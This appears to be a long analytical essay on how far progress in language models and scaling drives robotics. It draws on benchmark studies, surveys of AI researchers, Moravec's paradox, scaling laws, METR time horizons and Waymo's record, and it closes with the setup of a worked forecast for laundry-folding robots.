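A comparison of training compute suggests that language wasn't the main reason for the progress in robotics. Epoch AI estimates that the PaLM version of SayCan took about 40 times as much compute to train as π0.5, with nearly all of SayCan's compute going to its language model. Yet π0.5 did harder physical work three years later.

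Google DeepMind has kept its robotics work more closely tied to its largest models. Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, is built on the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0. Version 1.5, from September 2025, pairs a model that plans with one that moves the robot. But the clearest gain in 2026, from 9% to 56% in Figure's home trials, came from recordings of human behaviour.

### Whether a better language model makes a better robot

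Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*VLM4VLA*, January 2026) tested this directly by turning nine vision-language models into robot policies. They added the same small output network to each model, trained them all on the same robot data, and compared the resulting policies on three simulated benchmarks.

Starting from a trained model, rather than training the same network from scratch, tripled one policy's success rate on the benchmark SimplerEnv from 16% to 48%. Among trained models, general ability was a poor predictor of success at robot tasks. The correlation between the two was 0.84 on one benchmark but −0.36 and −0.19 on the others. With only nine models, the negative correlations can't be distinguished from no relationship. The smallest model, Kosmos-2, achieved 60% on SimplerEnv, while the largest, with about 18 times as many parameters, achieved 45%.

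Zhang and colleagues also gave some models extra training on questions about space and robots, such as which object is further left. This improved their answers but not their control of a robot. Adapting the part of the network that processes images made a big difference. When the researchers kept that part fixed, the success rate of the policy that had scored 48% fell to 24%. Keeping the numbers that represent individual words fixed changed it by about one point. This suggests that describing a spoon and grasping it require different visual information. It doesn't show that language is unimportant, because the rest of the language network remained adjustable. All the tests were in simulation, which limits how far the result applies to real robots.

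Amelia Michael argued in her newsletter ameliakmichael in August 2026 that robotics as a whole is "only weakly coupled" to progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Robot companies mostly use small, openly available models to interpret commands and identify objects. Physical Intelligence's π0 used a model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Michael writes that once a model can reliably recognise what is on the table, a better one doesn't necessarily produce better movements. Companies have copied the methods behind language models, such as training on as much data as possible, but new frontier models don't seem to affect robotics dramatically.

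Her argument fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. But the choice of small models is weaker evidence than it looks, because robots also need fast models. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, could issue only one to three commands a second. However, it performed better in unfamiliar situations than the 5-billion-parameter version, so some companies may be giving up useful knowledge for speed.

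Michael thinks the link could become much stronger. Frontier models might control robots themselves, or make the high-level decisions and call on specialised robot models for the movements. Frontier models might also build far more realistic simulations, work out the missing movements in existing videos, or invent better ways to train robots. Any of these could let developers skip much of the slow work of collecting real data. Forecasts that extend the current trend would then be too pessimistic.

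Michael admits that robots may need real-world data, even with frontier models. Coding agents are very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which she takes as possible evidence of this limit. The current approach might also produce very good robots before frontier models have much effect. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises people who mention the shortage of data and then imagine that a superintelligent AI could simply "solve robotics". This criticism applies to Michael's more ambitious ideas until someone demonstrates them, but she presents them as possibilities and acknowledges the data problem.

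### Frontier models at the controls

Michael's idea that frontier models could control robots themselves is the easiest to test. In *Claude plays robotics*, a report Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues connected general-purpose models from several companies to simulated robots and a real four-legged one. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. None could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models computed, but controlling a robot's legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

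The models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action (VLA) model and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. But on familiar tasks, every pair did worse than the VLA model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models tested, overruled the VLA model too often. On three new tasks that the VLA model never completed alone, the best supervisors sometimes succeeded. This is consistent with general knowledge helping mainly on tasks that the VLA model's training doesn't cover.

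Much of the models' difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor to place on the image from the gripper's camera, which told them what was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. In an office, Claude Opus 4.6 steered the real four-legged robot using a crosshair in the centre of its camera image. It noticed a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the can was out of the way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

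Even so, newer models generally did better. The overall score across the simulated robots and tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, although these are chat models without training in robotics. This is evidence that progress in language can lead directly to progress in robotics. The link is weak, but it may be stronger in models released since July.

### Two explanations of the same success

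The argument by analogy can be stated in probabilities. Under hypothesis A, a lack of computing power held back both language and robotics, and that obstacle is now largely gone. Under hypothesis B, language models succeeded because people had already written trillions of words, and no comparable record exists for robots. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees language models succeed should multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of that success if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are illustrative.

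| | A: shared obstacle | B: abundant text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success with language | 90% | 80% |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Probability after the success | 53% | 47% |

The success with language was likely under both hypotheses, so it raises the probability of A only from 50% to about 53%. Suppose the chance of capable household robots within ten years is 70% under A and 20% under B. The overall chance was 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% before the success and is 0.53 × 70% + 0.47 × 20% ≈ 46% after it.

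Success with language matters much more to someone who doubted that neural networks could learn such abilities at all. That doubt is hypothesis C, which in this example starts with a probability of 50%, with 25% each for A and B. If language had a 10% chance of success under C and robots have a 5% chance, the success with language lowers the probability of C to about 11% and raises the overall chance of capable robots from 25% to 42%. Language models were therefore good evidence against general pessimism about machine learning. Anyone who had already given up that pessimism, perhaps because of image recognition, should change their forecast very little.

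Other observations would better distinguish A from B. If developers gave a robot model much more computation but no new recordings, A predicts a large improvement and B a small one. These predictions are reversed if developers add recordings but no computation. If a policy trained almost entirely on simulation or generated video handled soft and slippery objects reliably, that would favour A, because computation would have made up for the missing recordings. If a robot improved when its developers replaced only the language model, that would support the direct route but wouldn't help decide between A and B.

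Figure's home trials come close to one of these tests, and their results support B. But pretraining on more recordings also takes more computation, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the recordings. If such a large gain from recordings had an 80% chance under B and a 30% chance under A, the probability of A would fall from 53% to 30%, which is more than it rose because of the language evidence.

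Hypothesis B doesn't necessarily mean that robots will progress slowly, however. If they are short of recordings, their progress depends on how quickly companies can make more or find substitutes, and the 20% in the example should rise as companies do so. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan says that thinking based on the paradox leads to false comfort about robotics. Someone who rejected no_op's analogy and concluded that capable robots must be far off would be making a similar mistake.

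## How forecasts based on "easy" and "hard" have turned out

Forecasters have used Moravec's paradox, or something like it, for almost forty years. Many of the dates they predicted have passed, so we can check whether calling a task "easy" or "hard" helped them work out when machines would do it.

### Moravec's computers and his robots

Moravec was close to right about hardware. In 1998 he expected that in the 2020s cheap computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his estimate for the human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 0.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. An operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computing power.

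He was much less successful with robots. In his 1999 book *Robot* he described four generations, each about a decade after the last:

| Expected by | Comparable animal | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Get around and do simple chores that programmers have set up |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learn from its own successes and failures |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearse a task in a model of the world before trying it |
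| 2040 | Human | Reason |

Moravec's examples of chores for robots in 2010 included vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage. Shops that year sold robots that vacuumed, but none that did all three. Figure's robots still often failed at household chores in September 2026, so the lizard-level robot Moravec forecast for 2010 is at least 16 years late. He expected reasoning to come last, but language models acquired a good deal of common sense from text before robots could do these chores reliably.

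This is a problem for the last step of no_op's argument, which goes from sufficient computing power to capable robots. Moravec thought a first-generation robot would need a few thousand MIPS. Desktop processors passed that speed well before 2010, but the robots did not arrive on time. A defender of no_op could reply that Moravec's estimates were too low because they covered running a robot and not training it. A 5,000-MIPS computer would have needed nearly 400,000 years to train Physical Intelligence's π0.5. This is a good reply, but it also means that nobody can predict when capable robots will arrive by comparing processors with brains.

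### Jobs that were supposed to be safe

After remarking in 1994 that the easy problems are hard, Pinker predicted that intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members. He said gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure "for decades to come".

Three decades later, Pinker looks right about gardeners and cooks. Watering plants and cooking were both near the bottom of Epoch AI's survey of robots. His forecast is weakest where, like no_op, he counted language as hard. Much of a receptionist's work is answering questions and booking appointments, which language models can do. Stock analysts and engineers still have jobs too, although language models can do more of their work than of a cook's, so even a correct ranking of what machines can do may be a poor guide to who is still employed.

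In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine instead of easy or hard. A task was routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They considered truck driving non-routine and saw limited opportunities for computers to replace people at it, though they gave no date. In 2010 Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, and in 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

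Driverless trucks have been slower to arrive. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. Driverless cars also still have trouble on highways. In November 2026, Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after several cars entered a construction closure. The three economists were wrong about driving in general, and their forecast about truck drivers has held up better than their reasoning. They assumed that somebody had to write the rules, but developers found that a network could learn most of them from examples.

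Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University took account of this in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They judged that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and named three bottlenecks that would protect the rest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Only the first is among the abilities that Moravec's paradox says are hard for machines, and it has lasted best. Machines became capable of creative work early, at least in text, images and music. Unlike Pinker, Frey and Osborne rated receptionists, restaurant cooks and groundskeepers as each more than 90% likely to be automatable. As of late 2026, only the rating for receptionists looks reasonable.

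Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes Frey and Osborne as saying that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write suitable rules. He says that deep learning proved them wrong. That is a little unfair, since they also argued that machine learning had already opened up many non-routine tasks, including driving. But he is right that forecasters tend to assume the next tasks to be automated will resemble the ones machines already do. As evidence, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images.

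### Laundry and essays

The largest collection of dated forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey in which 352 of them estimated when various milestones would become feasible. One was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Another was writing a history essay that would get a high grade at an American high school and pass a plagiarism check. The researchers gave laundry folding an even chance of being feasible by early 2022 (within 5.6 years) and the essay an even chance by early 2026 (within 9.6 years).

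The survey's respondents expected machines to be able to fold laundry four years before they could write essays. The samples were small, with 30 answers about laundry and 42 about essays, but essays came first by a wide margin. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the essay milestone to 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, while in 2026 robots were still much slower than people at folding laundry. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to, so laundry may be nearer than it looks, but it was certainly not feasible in 2022.

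Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. By then the order had changed. Alexander's figures for the two surveys come from respondents who named a year for a given probability, so his 2016 dates are a little earlier than those above:

| Task | Side of the paradox | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Hard | 2021 | 2027 | Still slower than a person in late 2026 |
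| Write a history essay | Disputed | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Win at the World Series of Poker | Easy | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Match the best in the Putnam mathematics contest | Easy | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | Easy | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, for theorems that people had posed |

(The Putnam date is when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human got 90.)

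Respondents put laundry about five years away in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander thinks many of them chose an interval that sounded right for that sort of problem instead of estimating a date. Across all 32 tasks, the typical forecast moved back by three years in the six years between the surveys. The poker forecast suggests that some respondents also weren't following the news, since they said beating a World Series champion would take until 2027 when a program had already done it three years before they made the forecast.

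The biggest errors were about mathematics. In 2016 researchers predicted that machines would master the two mathematical tasks decades after laundry, although proving a stated theorem is purely formal reasoning. Applying Moravec's paradox would have given the opposite order, which turned out to be correct.

Researchers were still making this mistake in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey's respondents, by then 2,778 of them, expected a robot to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years. They expected publishable theorems in 22 years and the solution of a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. Robots were still struggling to connect the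 cables inside a PC, according to Epoch AI's survey.

Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. None of these categories consists mainly of manual work, though healthcare includes surgeons. Evidently the researchers either had not absorbed Moravec's paradox, which is often repeated in their field, or didn't believe it.

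The survey respondents may also have pictured different things depending on the wording. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that machines could do every occupation by 2116, though the two milestones should be nearly equivalent. One explanation that Grace and colleagues consider is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task".

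Later forecasts moved towards the paradox in one respect. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys with the 2016 one. The forecast dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. The article doesn't include results from a 2024 survey, which Katja Grace had said should be out soon in a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

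All these dates are less certain than they look because they depend on how the survey's organisers combine the answers. The date researchers gave in 2016 for an AI-written bestselling novel is 2046 in Alexander's table, 2049 in the original paper and 2059 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 paper also found that a new group of researchers in 2019 expected the novel by 2034. The four-year gap between laundry and essays is therefore weak evidence, but the forty-year gap between laundry and theorems is harder to attribute to this uncertainty.

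### Scoring the researchers

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the researchers' 2016 forecasts using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

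The researchers scored 0.19. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. If they had multiplied or divided the time to every milestone by 1.5, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. Levermore also shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. So they had some idea of which tasks would come sooner, though he tried only one shuffle. Text and coding tended to progress faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing slower.

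The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to master tasks and the actual order. In both surveys, Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, was among the tasks they expected soonest, but AI still hadn't mastered it when he wrote. The game is also a good test of the labels "easy" and "hard" because it isn't obvious which one applies. It has fixed rules, like chess, but a player has to see the towers and judge how they will topple.

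The paradox gives the right order in two important comparisons that the experts got wrong: machines could write essays before they could do laundry, if essays count as easy, and they could prove theorems before they could wire a house. But it classes recognising objects in photographs and driving a taxi as hard, and other comparisons involving these tasks go against it. Machines became good at recognising objects in the years after 2012, and Waymo was running taxis commercially five years before a program topped the Putnam contest. Machines proved simple theorems in the 1950s and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so tasks labelled "easy" have taken up to seventy years. With such a wide range, the label can't be used to predict when machines will master a task, and it doesn't reliably predict which tasks they will master first.

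Essay writing shows a further weakness in the paradox. If writing is formal reasoning, the paradox correctly predicted that machines would write essays before they could do laundry. If writing is commonsense language and belongs on the hard side, as no_op holds, the paradox did not predict which would come first. People can choose between these classifications after seeing the result, so the paradox can never be proved wrong.

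### The tasks nobody mentions

Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the examples come from the tasks AI researchers choose to study. Researchers study tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, because people show that the tasks are possible. They also study tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because these are profitable. They have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts.

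Leaving out those two groups can create a pattern that isn't there. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in the world, and difficulty for people is in fact a good guide to difficulty for machines (the counts are invented):

| All tasks | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 400 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 400 |

Now suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only one in twenty of the others:

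| Tasks people discuss | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 20 | 100 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 20 |

For tables as even as these, the correlation is the product of the two cells where people and machines agree, minus the product of the two where they differ, divided by the product of the two row totals:

all tasks: (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) ÷ (500 × 500) = +0.6

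tasks people discuss: (20 × 20 − 100 × 100) ÷ (120 × 120) ≈ −0.67

In the full set, only 20% of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Among the easy tasks that people discuss, the share is 83%. Anyone who learned about AI from talks and articles would expect tasks that are easy for people to be hard for machines, and vice versa, and would be wrong about most tasks.

The LessWrong post on the availability heuristic reaches a similar conclusion from the way people forget unsurprising examples. Its author doesn't think that what is hard for people is easy for machines, or that the same tasks are hard for both, and concludes that a task being easy for us tells us very little about how hard it is for machines. One reader replied that the popular belief in opposite strengths also makes people complacent. If it were true, teams of people and machines should beat either alone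 for a long time, but in chess they did so only briefly.

Both arguments show that familiar examples can't establish the popular version of the paradox, but we can't infer the true correlation from either argument, because the 400s and 100s are invented and could as easily have been reversed.

Narayanan says that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and no study described here contradicts him. A proper test would need a list of tasks chosen regardless of whether they interest AI researchers, and separate measures of how hard each task is for people and for machines. The researcher surveys come closest, but their organisers picked the 32 tasks as milestones in AI, which is the kind of selection Narayanan criticises. Frey and Osborne's list of 702 occupations is much more representative, but they labelled only 70 by hand and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Their labels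 were also opinions about the future rather than measurements.

### Erdil's reply

Erdil agrees that the correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is weak at best, but he disputes that the two are unrelated. He thinks the brain works on much the same principles as an artificial neural network, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other. In his view, the connection is difficult to see because natural selection has improved some human abilities far more than others. Multiplying ten-digit numbers and recognizing cats in a photograph differ both in how hard they are and in how well evolution has equipped us for them.

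If this is right, human difficulty should be a fair guide when comparing tasks that evolution prepared us for equally well, and a poor one otherwise. The record fits reasonably well. Machines did school arithmetic before contest problems, and they have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. In laundry, robots manage napkins better than T-shirts, and T-shirts better than jeans. There are exceptions, such as Physical Intelligence finding it harder to get a robot to make a peanut butter sandwich than to use a key. Nobody chose these examples at random, so Narayanan's objection applies to them too.

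Erdil's version would help someone forecast which garment a robot will master next. It helps much less with comparing language and physical skill, because they are in different groups and the forecaster would have to know how much evolution has favoured each. His ranking of jobs has been correct so far, but language models were already writing a lot of code when he published it in December 2024.

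Narayanan suggests judging difficulty by how easily a machine's attempts can be graded, rather than by biology. A machine can get very good at chess because it learns at once whether a move worked, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Mathematics supports him, since a computer can check a formal proof. On this view, physical skill is somewhere in between, because a robot can often tell whether it has folded a shirt, but each attempt requires folding a real one.

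### False comfort and false confidence

The label "hard" has encouraged people to think they can ignore robots for now. Narayanan calls this false comfort and cites computer vision as a warning. People used it as a standard example of Moravec's paradox until the breakthrough of 2012. A problem can look hopeless until someone finds the one thing needed to solve it, and knowing only that the problem is "hard" doesn't help anyone predict the breakthrough.

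He argues that new technology spreads slowly enough for us to react once a capability exists, so he doesn't conclude that we need better forecasts. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electricity. Waymo was testing cars on public roads for more than a decade before many politicians began to think about drivers' jobs. Chatbots are a counterexample, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within a few years. But a chatbot needs only a web page, while somebody has to build, deliver and repair each robot, so his argument is stronger for robots than for software.

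The opposite error is to see machines succeed at one impressive task and expect them to succeed at others. In the spring of 2016, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do laundry in less than six years. Image recognition had just become reliable, and a program had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. The researchers' confidence was understandable but misplaced, because neither advance gave robots what they need to handle cloth. Expecting household robots because chatbots are fluent relies on the same faulty reasoning, even if the robots do arrive this time.

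## What current robotics forecasts rest on

In September 2025 Sergey Levine, a roboticist who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2030, for a robot that could run a house by itself. Patel got the number only by narrowing the range step by step in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine would rather have forecast when robots would begin doing work that customers want. He hoped that would take one or two years, and Physical Intelligence's wheel loader was on a commercial job in Utah after thirteen months.

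Levine expects that once robots are in use, the data they produce will lead to further progress. They would record their experience, the people working beside them would correct them, and the next model would learn from both. His team has already improved π0.5 just by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do next. He also counts on language models for common sense. A robot can use one to predict what is likely to happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign, rather than learn by falling over. His forecast uses language models directly, so it doesn't need no_op's analogy.

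Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence had between a tenth and a hundredth as much data as developers use to train models on images and text, and he didn't know whether robots would need that much. Patel objected that millions of people already use language models without setting off any obvious cycle of self-improvement. Levine replied that such a cycle exists but still relies on people to study what the models do and adjust them. His forecast date depends on removing a bottleneck, the lack of experience from real use, and he didn't calculate it from a measured trend. He mentioned Moravec's paradox only to explain why his robots manage with about one second of memory. He thinks well-practised movements need little memory, so dexterity should come before memory and planning.

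Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He based that range on an informal trend, having seen no improvement in widely used robot hands in the forty years before 2018. He also expects that no robot able to get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, will be on sale before 2030, even at a high price, and that no affordable one will be on sale before 2035. His reason was that "what is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots", the popular form of Moravec's paradox.

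In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, because videos of hands show motion but not force or touch. He adds that neural networks succeeded with speech only after engineers had prepared the signal, for example by splitting it into frequency bands, a technique from telephone research on what listeners need to hear. His argument would be wrong if robots trained mostly on video became dexterous. Physical Intelligence's robot has already turned a key without force sensors, so the missing data isn't a complete barrier.

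Most of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates, so those predictions come true if nothing happens. He seems to treat them as rough expectations too. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were in "real danger" because nobody had shown one in a laboratory, but slow progress can't refute a prediction that something won't come sooner. He also complained that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets. Figure's September trials in 30 unfamiliar homes address part of that complaint, although folding towels and making beds don't test a robot on stairs.

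Levine and Brooks both have companies to promote. Levine's sells general-purpose robot models, and Brooks's sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. Neither man based his date on a measured trend. Generalist has measured several trends but has given no date for a household robot. The 2023 survey, in which AI researchers put a robot electrician 17 years away, predates all of these measurements.

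### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as developers add data, computation or parameters. For data, Generalist used the usual power law for GEN-0:

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, D_c is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the error L falls as D grows. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. Each doubling therefore removes about 5% of the error if α is 0.076, a well-known figure for language models, and about 29% if α is 0.5.

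Such a law forecasts whatever L measures, which for GEN-0 is the error in predicting the next movement in a recording. Generalist used the formula to estimate how well a model would predict movements in clothes handling after training on a billion recorded movement sequences. In separate blind comparisons, real robots also succeeded more often after more pretraining, and some reached 99% when they also had over 550 hours of task data, but the formula doesn't give a success rate. Generalist reported in August 2026 that GEN-1.5's movement error was still falling, which is encouraging but can't be used to predict when robots will fold laundry.

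Sartor and Thompson's earlier meta-analysis, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), did use success rates. They searched 327 papers, found that 13% contained some kind of scaling study, and fitted a separate curve to each study with at least three data points. They concluded that performance in robotics follows a power law and improves faster than in language. Both conclusions are uncertain. Their curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through three points even if performance doesn't follow a power law. The language exponents they list describe prediction error, which isn't comparable with success at a task. All 24 of their studies of scaling with computation came from one paper.

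Experiments in 2026 were larger, and several measured success directly. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose steadily as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three kinds of robot. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports that success on real robots in unfamiliar conditions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training hours, across five amounts of data from 200 to 3,000 hours. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) instead reports a power law for the failure rate on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole.

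A straight line and a power law can fit the same test results but give very different forecasts beyond them. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time, and doubling its data raises this to 70%. If every doubling adds ten points, the robot will reach 99% with about 15 times the original data. If every doubling instead cuts failures by a quarter, starting with the drop from 40% to 30%, it will need about 7,000 times the original data. The straight line has to bend eventually because no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the larger estimate is probably more accurate for high reliability.

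Precision adds to the cost. *The Curse of Precision* gives the number of demonstrations N needed for a fixed success rate as

log N = a + b ÷ (P − c),

where P is the tolerance, a and b are constants, and c is a limit that no amount of data overcomes. Suppose c is 1 millimetre and tightening the tolerance from 3 to 2 millimetres takes ten times the data. Tightening it from 2 to 1.5 millimetres then takes another hundred times. (The millimetres are invented.) A towel forgives errors of a centimetre and a shirt button doesn't, so a trend measured on towels says little about buttons.

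Even the shape of the scaling curve is uncertain. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies networks that predict what a robot's surroundings will look like after its next movements. It fitted curves to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. The standard power law's predictions were off by about three times as much as those of a version whose exponent changes with the amount of computation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that nobody has yet established a dependable link between prediction error and success on a working robot. Most success rates come from tens or hundreds of trials, so exponents fitted to them are also imprecise.

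*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computation during a single attempt. None of them covers the process Levine's forecast depends on, in which a robot keeps turning experience on the job into lasting skill.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks and one physical skill, driving. Horizons were doubling every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's driver-assistance system. METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time for software was about 3.6 months, so the gap has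 probably not closed.

The driving figure comes from owners' reports of how far the car goes before a person has to take over. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This is 50% when

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

For a 99% chance of success, a task must be about 69 times shorter than one with a 50% chance. Task length must double about six times to grow 69-fold, which takes about two years at the rate for software and about ten at Tesla's. A system can therefore reach a 50% chance of success on a task a decade before it is reliable enough for a customer to pay for.

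METR warns that Tesla owners may turn on self-driving mainly where they expect it to work, and that Waymo is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data. There is hardly any data on robots that handle objects. The 2025 comparison includes RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, only in its appendix. METR (2026) mentions in passing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but a single measurement can't show a trend. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are still mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

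No one can yet estimate a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Software tasks can run in parallel on a server, but a household robot would have to do hundreds of real chores in different homes. Figure has run 420 trials, so testing at this scale is possible for a company, at least on three chores.

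### Driverless cars

Driving is the best-documented case of a physical skill that machines have taken from demonstration to daily service. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, a US defence research agency held a competition for driverless cars in city traffic. In 2012, Brooks rode in a car from the Google project that became Waymo, and it took him along a highway and safely back to the office. In 2020, 33 years after the talk, the public could hail a driverless Waymo in Phoenix.

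Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference and the mileage are both large. By this measure, a machine can evidently become safer than people at driving, a skill on the hard side of Moravec's paradox.

A driverless car service can still need people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. According to Brooks, Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Crash rates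 don't measure this reliance on people, but it affects what the service costs and how fast it can grow.

Waymo has had more trouble keeping its service running on freeways than on city streets. According to Brooks, it withdrew from freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents. It later returned, but incidents involving construction closures led to a nationwide pause in November, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November because of the same incidents. One car had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and its city service continued. The first demonstration was on a freeway, and nearly forty years later unusual situations there, rather than ordinary driving, still stop the service.

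Patel asked Levine why household robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars. Levine answered that machine perception was poor when Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009 and is good now. He added that household robots can start work earlier and improve on the job, because a robot can usually correct a mistake with the dishes and learn from it, while a driving mistake may kill someone. This is a good reason to expect household robots to start sooner, but it is less convincing as a reason to think they will soon run a house alone for months, because in that time they will meet rare problems, as self-driving cars do with power cuts and closed roads. Levine himself says that handling objects is in some ways a much harder problem than driving.

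### A worked forecast: laundry in unfamiliar homes

Suppose someone wants to know when 10,000 households will own a robot that costs at most $20,000 and can, without remote help, correctly fold 99% of garments in homes it has never seen. All the numbers below are illustrative, though several start from published results.

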